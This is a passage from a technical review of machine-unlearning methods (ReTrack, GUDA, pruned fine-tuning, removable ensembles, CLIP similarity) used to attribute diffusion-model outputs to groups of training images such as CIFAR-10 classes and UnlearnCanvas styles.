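Suppose the network in the example had to give the same prediction at $x_t = 0.1$ and $x_t = 1.2$, where the targets are −0.78 and 0.22. The ratio is about 0.44 at the first value and 11.5 at the second. The best shared prediction is −0.18 with the ratio and −0.73 without it, because without the ratio nearly all the weight falls on $x_t = 0.1$, the value close to the removed image. Dropping the ratio therefore makes a finite network fit the area around the removed images more closely than retraining would, and other areas less closely.

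Using the ratio would also remove most of ReTrack's speed advantage. The loss would then have the same average gradient as continued training, so sampling near the removed images would change how noisy individual updates are but not their average direction.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, the ratio is also tiny near most removed images. If a CIFAR-10 picture differs from its nearest retained neighbor by a typical 0.3 per pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1, the ratio at the example's noise level would usually be below $e^{-300}$. Noised copies of that picture would then have practically no effect on training. ReTrack leaves the ratio out, so it can correct them quickly.

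This also weakens the claim that ReTrack's target is the retrained model. The retraining loss gives almost no weight to lightly noised pictures of the removed group, so the retrained model's predictions for them depend mostly on how it generalizes from other pictures. A model trained without ships may still denoise a slightly noisy ship quite well, because edges and smooth water look much the same in other pictures. ReTrack instead trains the model to turn that ship into its nearest neighbor among the retained pictures.

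The T-shirt test suggests that this can remove too much. Shi and colleagues used the same trained model as Alberti and colleagues, and 50 steps of ReTrack raised the NLL of the T-shirt from 0.81 to 8.28. The retrained model in the earlier study reached only 6.17. The comparison is approximate because the two studies measured slightly different starting values, 0.81 and 1.00. But ReTrack's result varied by only 0.03 across ten seeds, which suggests that the model had settled above the retrained model's level rather than overshooting in a few runs.

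### How few neighbors matter

*BEND* (Leghettas and Püschel, 2026) measured how many retained images influence ReTrack's target in Stable Diffusion. For 48 images that the model had memorized, it calculated an effective number of neighbors, $1/\sum_r w_r^2$, which is 1 when a single image has all the weight. This number was 1.00 up to step 400 of 1,000, 1.05 at step 800 and only 1.4 at the last step.

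This happens because the images have so many dimensions. Stable Diffusion's compressed images contain 16,384 numbers, so even two similar neighbors usually differ enough in squared distance that the closer one gets nearly all the weight. CIFAR-10 images contain 3,072 numbers, so the effect is probably weaker there but still strong at moderate noise.

The single neighbor was often very similar to the image that ReTrack was supposed to remove. Its average SSCD similarity to that image was 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the retained images as a whole. For 10 of the 48 images, the similarity exceeded 0.5, a level that earlier research associates with significant copying.

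Leghettas and Püschel treat redirecting the model to a near-copy as a fault, because their goal is to stop it from reproducing the memorized image. For attribution, this redirection can be correct, because a retrained model would also learn from any near-copy that remained in the training data. In this benchmark, however, Stable Diffusion generated the "retained" images from the same prompt, so a near-copy among them may itself come from the memorized image.

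Their own method, BEND, redirects to the plain average of the retained images. In the example, that average is 1.0, which makes the target −1.53, about twice the ideal −0.78. The plain average is right at very heavy noise, where all retained images are almost equally likely, but not at lower noise. Because an average of many pictures is blurry, BEND also searches for a loss that weights coarse and fine detail differently. It removed all 48 images at once with better image quality than ReTrack, but its target is less suitable for approximating retraining.

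### GUDA's version and its settings

Besides omitting the density ratio, Murata and colleagues depart from the exact retained-data loss in three ways. They use only $K$ neighbors, they train briefly, and they use a different preservation term. ReTrack preserves quality with ordinary training on retained images. GUDA instead keeps the predictions on retained images close to those of the full model:

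$$L_{\text{preserve}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;x_t\sim p_{\text{ret}}}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\text{full}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right].$$

Murata and colleagues chose this term because it made training more stable and worked for their text-to-image model. They acknowledge that it introduces a bias. Retraining can make a model slightly worse at retained images that resemble the removed ones, and this term discourages that change.

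The two terms can also conflict directly. At $x_t = 0.1$ in the example, the forget term's target is −0.78, while the preservation term's target is the full model's output, −0.26. With GUDA's weights of 0.03 for forgetting and 1 for preservation, the combined loss is lowest at −0.29, which is close to the full model's output. In ReTrack's original version, both terms have the target −0.78. The conflict should be much smaller for real images, because noised images from different classes overlap only at very heavy noise.

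These are the settings for CIFAR-10:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of unlearning | 20 epochs |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 |
| Nearest neighbors, $K$ | 10, by distance between pixel values |
| Weight of the forget term | 0.03 |
| Weight of the preservation term | 1 |
| Noise levels used in unlearning | steps 2,000 to 3,900 of 4,000 |

Each step uses one batch of removed images and one of retained images. Murata and colleagues also cap a KL divergence at 1.0 during training to keep the model from changing too abruptly.

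They do not explain the restricted range of noise levels, but the size of the corrections suggests a reason. Suppose the program adds noise $\epsilon$ to a removed image $x_g$ and redirects it to a neighbor $x_r$. The target is then

$$\epsilon + \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{\sigma_t}\,(x_g - x_r).$$

The factor multiplying the difference is about 0.04 at step 3,900 and about 1 at step 2,000. Near the start of the schedule, when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.99, the factor is about 10. A difference of 0.3 in a pixel value would then change the target by 3, which is three times the standard deviation of the noise. Leaving out the lower noise levels avoids these extreme corrections, which are also the least likely to resemble what a retrained network does.

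GUDA unlearns over only half of the noise schedule, but the ELBO covers all of it. In the other half, predictions change only because the network uses the same weights at every noise level. Murata and colleagues do not report how closely GUDA matches retraining at each level, so the size of any resulting error is unknown.

### Which settings affect the match

Murata and colleagues varied four settings, one at a time, and compared the resulting models with the reference models. The table gives the Top-1 agreement for each value.

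| Setting | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|
| Epochs | 10: 0.610; 20: 0.727; 30: 0.728; 40: 0.723; 50: 0.717 |
| Forget weight | 0.003: 0.520; 0.01: 0.702; 0.03: 0.727 |
| Neighbors, $K$ | 1: 0.725; 5: 0.726; 10: 0.727; 20: 0.720; 50: 0.727 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001: 0.727; 0.00003: 0.721; 0.0001: 0.729; 0.0003: 0.699 |

Too little unlearning reduces agreement the most. Stopping after 10 epochs instead of 20 lowers the number of matches by about 240 out of 2,048 pictures, and reducing the forget weight to a tenth lowers it by about 420. Training for longer than necessary does little harm. Going from 30 to 50 epochs lowers the number of matches by only about 23, which could be chance.

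The largest forget weight tested was 0.03, so the results do not show whether a higher weight would match retraining better or begin to damage the model.

The number of neighbors hardly matters. Shi and colleagues found the same in the T-shirt test, where the NLL stayed at about 8.28 for every value from 1 to 1,000. At moderate noise, the nearest neighbor probably has most of the weight. At very heavy noise, the neighbors count almost equally, but the choice among them changes little because the factor in the target is small. Murata and colleagues used at most 50 of the 45,000 retained images as neighbors, so their test does not rule out a small error at the heaviest noise, where the exact target would average over far more images.

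The settings matter most to someone who has no reference models. The agreement differs by more than 20 percentage points between forget weights of 0.003 and 0.03, and only a comparison with retraining shows which is better. A practical compromise would be to retrain without each of two or three groups in turn, choose the settings that best reproduce the scores for those groups, and use them for the rest. This would work only if the remaining groups respond similarly to unlearning.

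### Signs of too little or too much removal

When unlearning removes too little, the model still generates good pictures and behaves almost as it did before. Wu and colleagues found this when they tried to remove airplanes from a CIFAR-10 model with class labels. When they asked the model for airplanes, a classifier gave the images an average "airplane" probability of 0.97 before unlearning and 0.96 after continued training on the other classes. Image quality improved slightly, with FID falling from 9.63 to 8.21.

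Gradient ascent lowered the airplane probability to 0.61, but the classifier still recognized many airplanes. The model also became worse at generating images in general. FID rose to 76.73, and precision, which measures how realistic the images are, fell from 0.40 to 0.08.

A measure of forgetting can therefore be misleading without a measure of quality. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* that a model may fail to reproduce a removed image only because it has become worse overall. They removed 50 CelebA-HQ faces from a model one after another and measured both the similarity to the removed faces and the quality of newly generated ones.

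| Method | SSCD similarity to removed faces | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training | 0.86 | 20.4 |
| SISS | 0.68 | 38.8 |
| ReTrack | 0.41 | 31.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0.20 | 141.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.11 | 441.5 |

Gradient ascent scores best on similarity in this test, but its FID shows that the model no longer generates anything like a face.

Jeong and colleagues also found that the first face they unlearned could become more recognizable again as they unlearned later ones. GUDA avoids this problem because it starts from a fresh copy of the full model for every group.

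If unlearning removes too little, the unlearned models stay close to the full model and all the group scores are near zero. Small accidental differences between the models can then determine how the groups rank.

If unlearning damages the model, the ELBO falls even for pictures that the removed group did not influence. This can change the ranking of groups only if some unlearned models are damaged more than others. For example, if removing frogs harmed the model more than removing any other class, frogs would get a high score even for pictures of trucks and ships. A class that ranks near the top for almost every picture is therefore a warning sign, and researchers can check for it without retraining any models.

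## Removing a style from a text-to-image model

ReTrack's target depends only on the noised image, but a text-to-image model also receives a prompt. Removing a style takes both its images and its prompts out of the training data, so training on the retained data doesn't define what the model should predict for those prompts.

### Why the target is undefined

With prompts, the loss on the retained data is

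$$L_{\text{ret}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c)\,\sim\,\text{retained},\;t,\;\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right].$$

The best prediction is still an average over the images that could have produced $x_t$, but now only over the retained images with the prompt $c$. If every image with that prompt was in the removed group, there is nothing to average, so any prediction gives the same loss and ReTrack's formula for the weights becomes zero divided by zero. This cannot happen in a model without prompts, because Gaussian noise can turn any retained image into any $x_t$, even if the probability is tiny.

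A retrained model still generates a picture from such a prompt by generalizing from similar prompts and from what Stable Diffusion learned in pretraining, but the loss does not determine how it generalizes. The full model also has to generalize, since the test prompts use a sentence that appears nowhere in training. But it was trained on 400 Blue Blooming images with the same phrases in other sentences, while the retrained model was trained on phrases like "watercolor effect" only in prompts for other styles.

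Concept-unlearning methods redirect the model to an anchor, which can be a prompt, a class or a distribution. Alberti and colleagues point out that data unlearning has no such anchor, because a request to remove certain images does not specify what should replace them. Murata and colleagues therefore construct an anchor prompt for each removed image that keeps the original prompt's subject but describes a style the model should keep.

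### How GUDA writes an anchor prompt

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the removed image's prompt into its subject and its three style phrases.
2. Convert the phrases to vectors with CLIP, which can represent text as well as images. Average the vectors and scale the result to length 1. This gives $e_f$. Each retained style $s$ has a vector $e_s$ made from its own phrases.
3. Choose a retained style at random, giving more probability to styles with similar descriptions.
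4. Pick three of that style's phrases at random and combine them with the original subject.

The probability of choosing style $s$ in the third step is

$$\pi(s) = (1-\eta)\,\frac{\exp(\tau\, e_f\cdot e_s)}{\sum_{s'}\exp(\tau\, e_f\cdot e_{s'})} + \frac{\eta}{M},$$

where $M$ is the number of retained styles. The product $e_f\cdot e_s$ measures how similar the two descriptions are and is 1 if their vectors are identical. The temperature $\tau$ is 2.0, and a higher value would favor similar styles more strongly. The uniform share $\eta$ is 0.1, so one choice in ten ignores similarity.

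These settings give only a mild preference. Suppose that one of 59 retained styles has a similarity of 0.9 to the removed style and all the others have 0.6. The closest style is then chosen 2.9% of the time and each of the others 1.7% of the time. Most anchors therefore describe styles that are not especially close. (The paper describes training on all 60 styles, but the instructions that Murata and colleagues published with their code describe fine-tuning on only the 16 target styles, which would leave 15 to choose from.)

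In one published example, a Blue Blooming prompt is "Towers, artistic style featuring light washes, watercolor, atmospheric perspective". The anchor prompt, "A depiction of Towers, artistic style featuring contrasting, dynamic shapes, surrealistic", keeps the towers but replaces all three style phrases.

To use this pair, the program adds noise to the original Blue Blooming picture of towers. The frozen full model receives the noised picture with the anchor prompt and predicts the noise. The model being unlearned receives the same noised picture with the old prompt, and training moves its prediction toward the full model's:

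$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_f)-\epsilon_{\text{full}}(x_t,t,c_a)\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $c_f$ is the old prompt and $c_a$ is the anchor prompt. Since the program draws new anchors throughout training, the same old prompt is paired with many styles. The prediction that minimizes the loss is the average of the full model's predictions for those styles, weighted by how often each is drawn.

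GUDA's text-to-image version chooses the anchor style from the prompt alone, whereas ReTrack's weights depend on the noised picture. ReTrack therefore redirects a picture that still looks like a watercolor to the retained images closest to it. Even if the noised towers look much like a Cold Warm picture, GUDA is no more likely to choose Cold Warm as the anchor than it would be under heavy noise.

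The anchor prompts also resemble the training prompts less than Murata and colleagues intend. In six of their seven published examples, the program puts a new opening in front of the old one, as in "A depiction of A detailed view of Towers".

The settings for unlearning each style are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of unlearning | 2,000 steps |
| Batch size | 4 |
| Learning rate | 0.000002 |
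| Weight of the forget term | 1 |
| Weight of the preservation term | 2.0 |
| Temperature, $\tau$ | 2.0 |
| Uniform share, $\eta$ | 0.1 |

The preservation term is the same as for CIFAR-10, with prompts added. It has twice the weight of the forget term here, compared with about 33 times on CIFAR-10.

### What the anchor assumes

One of the method's two assumptions is that the full model's response to an anchor prompt is a good target, even though the full model was trained on the style being removed. This would be exactly right for an ideal model, because the best prediction for a prompt depends only on the images with that prompt. If all of those images are retained, removing others doesn't change the prediction.

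Real networks use the same weights for every prompt, so the full model's response to a Cold Warm prompt with "watercolor effect" probably depends partly on the Blue Blooming images that share the phrase. Retraining would remove that influence, but GUDA copies it into the unlearned model through both the anchors and the preservation term.

The full model can also pick up the removed style from the noised picture. At low noise, the towers still look like a Blue Blooming watercolor, and the full model can denoise such pictures. It may largely restore the watercolor whatever the prompt describes, in which case the forget term changes little at those noise levels.

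The other assumption is that a model that had never seen the style would respond to its prompt as if it described another retained style. The towers example makes this doubtful. Stable Diffusion almost certainly learned what "watercolor" means in pretraining, and the reference model starts from those weights. It would probably still produce something like a watercolor when given the old prompt, whereas GUDA trains the model to respond as if the prompt described surreal, contrasting shapes.

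If so, the ELBO of a watercolor of towers would fall further after unlearning than after retraining, and Blue Blooming's score would be too high. The inflation is unlikely to be equal across styles, so the ranking could change too. Redirecting "watercolor" discards a clear meaning that the reference model keeps, whereas redirecting "varied", one of the phrases for the Crayon style, probably discards less because the word hardly describes a look.

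Scores for less influential styles depend on how far unlearning one style changes the model's response to prompts for other styles. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured this on UnlearnCanvas with a concept eraser. After they erased Abstractionism, the model lost the most accuracy on styles whose names had similar text vectors. They trace this to the cross-attention layers, which apply the same linear operations to every text vector, so a change that affects one vector also affects similar ones. Retraining without a style can also weaken similar styles, but not necessarily by the same amount.

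### Testing three kinds of anchor

Murata and colleagues compared their anchors with two simpler versions. One chooses the retained style uniformly at random, and the other deletes the style phrases, leaving the subject. The table shows how well the resulting rankings agree with those of the reference models.

| Anchor prompt | Top-1 agreement | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retained style, weighted by similarity | 0.456 | 0.239 |
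| Retained style, chosen uniformly | 0.447 | 0.104 |
| Style phrases deleted | 0.400 | 0.118 |

For the most influential style, weighting by similarity makes almost no difference. It matches the reference models on 146 of the 320 pictures, compared with 143 for uniform choice. This is expected because the two ways of choosing are nearly the same at a temperature of 2.0.

Deleting the style phrases gives 128 matches, probably because the noised picture is then the only source of information about the style. Given a noised Blue Blooming picture and a prompt that mentions only towers, the full model may well denoise the picture back to Blue Blooming. The target would then be close to what the model already predicts, and unlearning would remove too little. Describing a different style at least moves the prediction away from Blue Blooming.

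The Spearman correlations are harder to explain. Weighting by similarity more than doubles the correlation compared with choosing uniformly, even though it only slightly changes how often each style is chosen. Another finding by Lee, Mai and colleagues suggests one mechanism. In the anchor-based eraser they studied, the changes to the model's weights depended mostly on the anchor, and models that unlearned different concepts with the same anchor changed in very similar ways.

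Uniform choice gives all 16 unlearned models nearly the same mixture of anchors, and deletion gives them the same plain prompts. The models might then differ too little to rank the minor styles. Similarity weighting makes the mixtures only slightly more distinct, so this difference may not explain the whole gap.

Chance may account for some of the difference between the three versions. The 320 pictures all depend on the same 16 unlearned models, so an accident in one training run can affect many rankings. Murata and colleagues also chose the temperature and uniform share by trying several values. If they judged those values by agreement on the same pictures, the comparison favors the weighted version, because the other two have nothing to tune. Their code includes all three versions, so other researchers could repeat the test with new seeds.

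### Why the test prompts leave out style names

If a test prompt included the style name "Blue Blooming", a method could find the correct style by matching the name, without learning anything about the training images. The original captions also barely describe what a style looks like, so a model trained on them might associate a label with certain pictures without connecting it to brushwork or color. Replacing the names with descriptive phrases is meant to address both problems.

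Murata and colleagues choose each style's five phrases with the score

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $n$ is how often a phrase occurs in descriptions of the style's images, and $m$ is the number of styles in which it is reasonably common. A phrase that occurs 40 times and is common in four styles scores 20, the same as a phrase that occurs 20 times and belongs to one style only. The square root makes the penalty for sharing fairly mild, so general phrases can survive.

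Training prompts begin in different ways, such as "A depiction of Dogs" or "A detailed view of Dogs", and then list three of the phrases. Test prompts always begin with "An artwork of" and list the phrases in a different order, set by a fixed rule based on the style and subject. This prevents a method from succeeding by recognizing whole training prompts.

It does not remove every textual clue, because the phrases are the same. GUDA's unlearning redirects prompts with these phrases, so a style whose phrases appear in the test prompt may score highly partly for that reason. The reference models have a similar sensitivity because they were never trained on the removed prompts, but they retained the words' pretrained meanings.

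Some of the phrases are also vague. The published test prompt for Crayon describes horses as "whimsical, energetic, varied", and "energetic" also appears in the prompt for Abstractionism. The Dadaism prompt includes both "warm" and "warm tones", and "warm" also appears in the Defoliation prompt. A picture from such a prompt may not clearly belong to any one style. This makes the test more realistic, but it also makes a near tie for the top style more likely.

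### How concept erasers choose a replacement

*SELECT* (2025) gives a general formula for concept erasure, which moves the model's response to the target concept toward the original model's response to an anchor while keeping its responses to other concepts the same. GUDA's loss has the same form, but the two methods differ in their criteria for a good anchor.

To erase an artist's style, methods often use a generic replacement prompt. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) maps "a painting by" a named artist to "a painting", and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses "a painting in the style of an artist". For objects, *Differential Vector Erasure* uses the immediate parent category if there is an obvious one, and otherwise a clearly different concept of the same kind.

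In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of replacement concept affects erasure. They erased each of five object classes from Stable Diffusion using seven replacements: a synonym, two closely related concepts, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. They then used a classifier to check which of 25 classes the model could still generate. Synonyms did the least damage to other classes but erased the target least effectively. Among the remaining replacements, closely related concepts preserved the other classes best, for instance when one breed of spaniel replaced another. An empty prompt had a similar effect to an unrelated concept.

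But similarity in meaning is not always enough. In *AutoAnchor*, Wen, Zeng and Ding (2026) first built anchors by averaging the text vectors of related concepts, then adjusted each anchor until it produced cross-attention maps like the target's, meaning that it influenced the same parts of the picture. They tested both versions on Van Gogh's style, using CLIP to measure how well pictures still matched prompts for it.

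*Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2023) presents an early anchor-based eraser. For this method, the match was 30.85 with the original anchor, 31.29 with the averaged anchor and 25.02 after the adjustment, where lower values mean better erasure. Across seven erasers, the averaged anchors clearly weakened removal in three and strengthened it in two. GUDA also chooses its anchors by text similarity alone, but a stronger eraser would not necessarily bring it closer to retraining.

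Deleting words also works better for erasure than for GUDA. *TEA* (2026) presents a method for blocking unsafe images and tests it with anchors that omit the unsafe word. Attacks on the model succeeded slightly more often with these anchors, and the largest increase on any benchmark was from 1.20% to 4.00%. But TEA uses anchors only to mark the safe side of a boundary and never trains the model to copy its response to them, so a poor anchor matters less.

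*TILDE* (2026) observes that many erasure methods choose an anchor, the concept that replaces the erased one, but leave implicit the resulting distribution of images. In attribution, the target is the distribution that a model retrained without the style would produce, so researchers can test an anchor directly. They could give the original prompt to a retrained reference model and each candidate anchor to the full model, then see which anchor brings the full model's noise predictions closest to the reference model's. Murata and colleagues already have 16 reference models for this.

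## Alternatives to fine-tuning a group away

GUDA changes the full model's weights with a loss designed for unlearning. Other methods don't use such a loss. Some still produce a model without the group, either by shrinking the full model and training it briefly on the retained data, or by building the model from parts that can be switched off. Others score training images by their relation to the generated image, without producing a model that excludes the group.

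| Method | Model without the group? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning and brief fine-tuning | Yes, approximately | How the model would behave after training on a chosen combination of groups |
| Ensemble with removable parts | Yes, with no trace of the group | How the picture changes when the parts trained on the group are off |
| CLIP similarity | No | Which group looks most like the picture |
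| Gradient scores | No | Which training images would affect the model's predictions for the picture most if each were removed alone |
| Unlearning the generated picture | No | Which training images the model handles worse after losing the picture |

### Pruning the model and fine-tuning it briefly

To estimate Shapley values, Lu and colleagues needed hundreds of models trained on different combinations of contributors. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* describes how they made this affordable:

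1. Prune the full model by removing the weights closest to zero.
2. Fine-tune the smaller model on all the data to restore its quality.
3. For each combination of contributors, fine-tune a copy on those contributors' images alone, using the ordinary training loss.

They tested this on 20 classes of small photographs (CIFAR-20), 50 celebrities from CelebA-HQ and 258 Post-Impressionist artists. For the artists, they trained only a small add-on to Stable Diffusion.

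| | CIFAR-20 | CelebA-HQ | Post-Impressionist art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable weights, before and after pruning | 35.7 and 19.8 million | 274 and 70.9 million | 5.1 and 2.6 million |
| Fine-tuning steps per combination | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Property of the model under study | Inception Score | Diversity of faces | Aesthetic score |
| Speedup over retraining, including image generation | 5.3 times | 10.4 times | 18.6 times |
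| Speedup in training alone | 18 times | 19 times | 42 times |

The overall speedups are smaller because each model also has to generate images before its diversity or aesthetic quality can be measured. A group score requires no new images, so the figures for training alone are more relevant. Most of the reduction in training time comes from training briefly, not from pruning. On CIFAR-20, retraining took 77 minutes, fine-tuning the unpruned model took 6, and fine-tuning the pruned one took 4.

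Lu and colleagues prove that the error of this shortcut stays within a fixed bound as the number of fine-tuning steps grows without limit. The proof assumes a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Gradient descent then approaches the minimum from any starting weights. With learning rate $\alpha$, the loss after $k$ steps is above the minimum by at most

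$$\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{start}}-\theta_{\text{best}}\rVert^2}{2\alpha k},$$

so twice as many steps halve the bound. The remaining error is the difference between the best pruned model and the best unpruned one. Lu and colleagues assume that this difference has a limit but do not calculate it.

A neural network's loss is not convex, and the starting weights can matter greatly, as they did for the traces of Korean in the bilingual model. The proof also applies to infinitely many steps, whereas the actual runs took 200 to 1,000.

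A more practical worry is that pruned fine-tuning ends with ordinary continued training on retained data. In the T-shirt test, such training almost stopped the model from generating T-shirts but hardly lowered the probability it assigned to the T-shirt picture. Pruned fine-tuning could fail in the same way, and Lu and colleagues did not measure properties that would reveal this.

Across 100 combinations of CIFAR-20 classes, the average FID between images from the shortcut models and images from retrained ones was 25.5 for pruned fine-tuning, 43.1 for fine-tuning without pruning and 145.2 for gradient ascent without pruning. Pruning therefore seems to bring the images closer to those from retrained models, as well as improving speed. But there is no FID for two models retrained with different seeds, so it is hard to judge how good 25.5 is. FID also compares whole sets of images, so a low value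 does not guarantee the right likelihood for any one image.

### Redundant groups and the Shapley value

Lu and colleagues also found that leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing one contributor from the full data, are weak predictors of how models trained on other combinations of contributors perform. They retrained models on 100 random subsets, each containing half the contributors. For each subset, they added up its contributors' scores and used the total to predict the model's Inception Score, diversity or aesthetic score. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured values, so 100% means the predicted order was exactly right.

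| Scores | CIFAR-20 | CelebA-HQ | Post-Impressionist art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, by retraining | 30.7% | −1.2% | 3.7% |
| Shapley values, by pruned fine-tuning | 61.5% | 26.3% | 61.4% |

(Two tables in the appendix give 61.4% as the result for the artists without pruning and 51.6% as the result with it. Either figure is far above 3.7%.)

Redundancy is one reason for the difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training on either Blue Blooming or Cold Warm raises a certain picture's ELBO by 10 compared with training on neither, and that training on both also raises it by 10. Removing one style then leaves the ELBO unchanged because the other is still there, so both leave-one-out scores are zero.

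The Shapley value averages over the possible orders in which the styles could join the training data. Each style adds 10 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10-0)+\tfrac{1}{2}(10-10)=5.$$

Removing both styles lowers the ELBO by 10. The Shapley values add up to this amount, while the leave-one-out scores add up to zero. However, removing Blue Blooming alone doesn't change the ELBO, so its leave-one-out score of zero is correct and its Shapley value of 5 overstates the effect. If ten styles were interchangeable, each would have a Shapley value of 1 and a leave-one-out score of zero.

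A LOGO score near zero can mean that a group is irrelevant or that another group can replace it. Someone deciding whether to delete one group doesn't need to distinguish these cases, but someone dividing payments among artists does. Payments based on leave-one-out scores would give nothing to two artists whose work is interchangeable, even if the model needs the work of at least one of them.

The comparison in the table also favors Shapley values in some ways. Lu and colleagues estimate these values by sampling combinations and finding the values whose sums best fit the results. The LDS then tests how well sums of scores predict the results for other combinations, which is very close to what the fitting optimizes. Leave-one-out scores describe small departures from the full data, so predicting the results of models trained on half of it is a hard test for them.

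Noise may explain part of the result for the artists. The aesthetic score was the 90th percentile among only 50 generated images. Removing the 40% of artists with the highest Shapley values lowered it by just 1.9%, so the effect of removing one of the 258 artists is probably too small to distinguish from random variation.

Shapley values do not always take less compute than leave-one-out retraining. For CIFAR-20, Lu and colleagues used 500 combinations at about 18 minutes each, or about 150 GPU-hours, while leave-one-out retraining for the same 20 classes takes about 33. With only 100 combinations, the pruned Shapley values had an LDS of −5%. For 258 artists, however, 1,000 pruned combinations take fewer than 180 GPU-hours, while leave-one-out retraining would take about 850.

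Lu and colleagues also computed leave-one-out scores by fine-tuning, which is the closest of their experiments to LOGO. On CIFAR-20, the LDS was −66% for plain fine-tuning, 27% for pruned fine-tuning and 31% for retraining. The result for plain fine-tuning shows that brief training on retained data may not be enough. The result for pruned fine-tuning is encouraging, but two sets of scores can have a similar LDS and still rank the contributors differently. Only a direct comparison with the retrained scores would show whether the rankings agree.

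### Switching off parts of an ensemble

In 2023, Dai and Gifford proposed an ensemble method that removes a group completely just by switching off the models trained on it. The method depends on dividing the data carefully.

Each group gets a unique code of zeros and ones, with one digit for each model. A 1 means that the model trains on the group. Every code has the same number of ones. With eight models and four ones per code, there are 70 possible codes, enough for the 60 styles in UnlearnCanvas. With twenty models and ten ones, there are 184,756, so the number of models needed grows only slowly with the number of groups.

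Removing one group never removes another completely, because the rules forbid identical codes. Switching off Blue Blooming's four models would switch off all four models trained on Cold Warm only if both groups' codes had their ones in the same places.

However, the remaining groups do not keep equal weight. With eight models, four remain after removing Blue Blooming. A style whose code shares three ones with Blue Blooming's now appears in only one of the four, while a style whose code shares none appears in all four. The picture may therefore change partly because the balance among the remaining styles has shifted. Dai and Gifford prove that keeping the balance equal after every removal takes at least as many models as groups, so 60 styles would need at least 60 models.

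So although removal is complete, the result is not the model that retraining would give. The ensemble also has to exist from the start, so the method doesn't work on a finished model like Stable Diffusion. Each denoising step requires a prediction from every model in the ensemble.

To search a large training set, Dai and Gifford approximate further. They calculate how the finished picture would respond to a small change in each model's weight in the average, then use one matrix multiplication to estimate the effect of removing any training image, without generating the picture again.

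### When influence fades

The ensembles made it possible to measure the effect of removing each item from much larger data sets. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images each, using seven public collections. For each generated picture, they removed each item in turn, regenerated the picture from the same noise and recorded the largest change. An item was a single image in 16 ensembles. In six others it was all photographs of one person, and in the remaining two it was all works by one artist.

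The largest change became smaller as the training set grew. A power law fitted the decline fairly well for changes measured in pixels ($R^2 = 0.85$) and less well for changes measured with CLIP ($R^2 = 0.59$). In a test on handwritten digits with purely black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever training image was left out.

An ensemble might have unusually stable outputs because it averages many models, so Dai and Gifford repeated the test with ordinary diffusion models. They trained 1,282 of them on sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, leaving out one image at a time. Leaving out an image again had less effect with the larger set. This supports the main finding, although only at a very small scale.

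They also tested whether the effect shrinks only because one item becomes a smaller share of the data. They randomly divided the digits into 96 groups and increased the number of images in every group. Removing one group always removed about 1% of the data, but its effect still declined as the groups grew.

That result matters for small groups, but it may not carry over fully to artistic styles. A random group of digits has close substitutes in the other 95 groups, whereas removing Blue Blooming removes every example of that style, so its influence could fade more slowly. The evidence about artists is also limited to two ensembles. One was trained on 1,336 artworks and the other on 50,000, apparently from different collections, so training set size may not be the only reason they differ.

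In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that if no single removal changes a picture, it makes little sense to attribute the picture to any single item. The two interchangeable styles show a limit of this argument, since neither is necessary on its own but removing both has a large effect. Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy causes the fading, and they say their findings do not rule out attribution to larger subsets. They leave open whether a coarser division of the data would avoid the fading.

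Fading influence makes small groups harder to measure in LOGO experiments. If a group's true score falls to a tenth of its original value while seed noise stays the same, researchers need 100 times as many training runs to measure it with the same relative precision. More runs do not reduce systematic errors in unlearning, which could easily be larger than the score itself. Combining similar artists into one larger group may give a clearer result, but it would no longer separate their contributions.

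Dai and Gifford measured changes in the picture, so group scores, which depend on the ELBO, might fade at a different rate.

### Similarity to a group

The simplest alternative ignores the model altogether and compares images by their CLIP vectors. Murata and colleagues define a group's similarity to a generated picture $x$ as the average over the images in the group $G$:

$$\mathrm{CLIPA}_G(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x'\in G}\cos\big(v(x),\,v(x')\big),$$

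where $v$ gives an image's CLIP vector and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

This formula doesn't depend on how the model learned, so a group would get the same score whether or not it was in the training data. The score can still be a useful guess, because models often learn a style from images in that style. But it cannot show that the model would have learned the style equally well from another group.

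Averaging can also hide a few very relevant images. Suppose 10 of a style's 400 images have a similarity of 0.95 to the picture and the other 390 have 0.5. The average is 0.51, so a style whose images all have a similarity of 0.6 ranks higher, even though the picture may be a near-copy of one of the first style's images. Ranking by maximum similarity reverses the order, but then one accidental resemblance can decide the result.

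Dai and Gifford tested whether similarity gives correct attributions. They attributed each generated picture to the item containing the most similar training image, then removed that item and regenerated the picture. If the new picture was still most similar to the removed item, the resemblance could not have come from training on it, so they counted the attribution as false.

Pictures also change for unrelated reasons, which would hide some false attributions. The estimated rate of false attribution corrects for this by dividing the share of attributions that stayed the same after the named item was removed by the share that stayed the same after an unrelated item was removed. For example, if these shares were 60% and 80%, the estimated rate would be 75%. The rate rose with the size of the training set for both pixel distance and CLIP.

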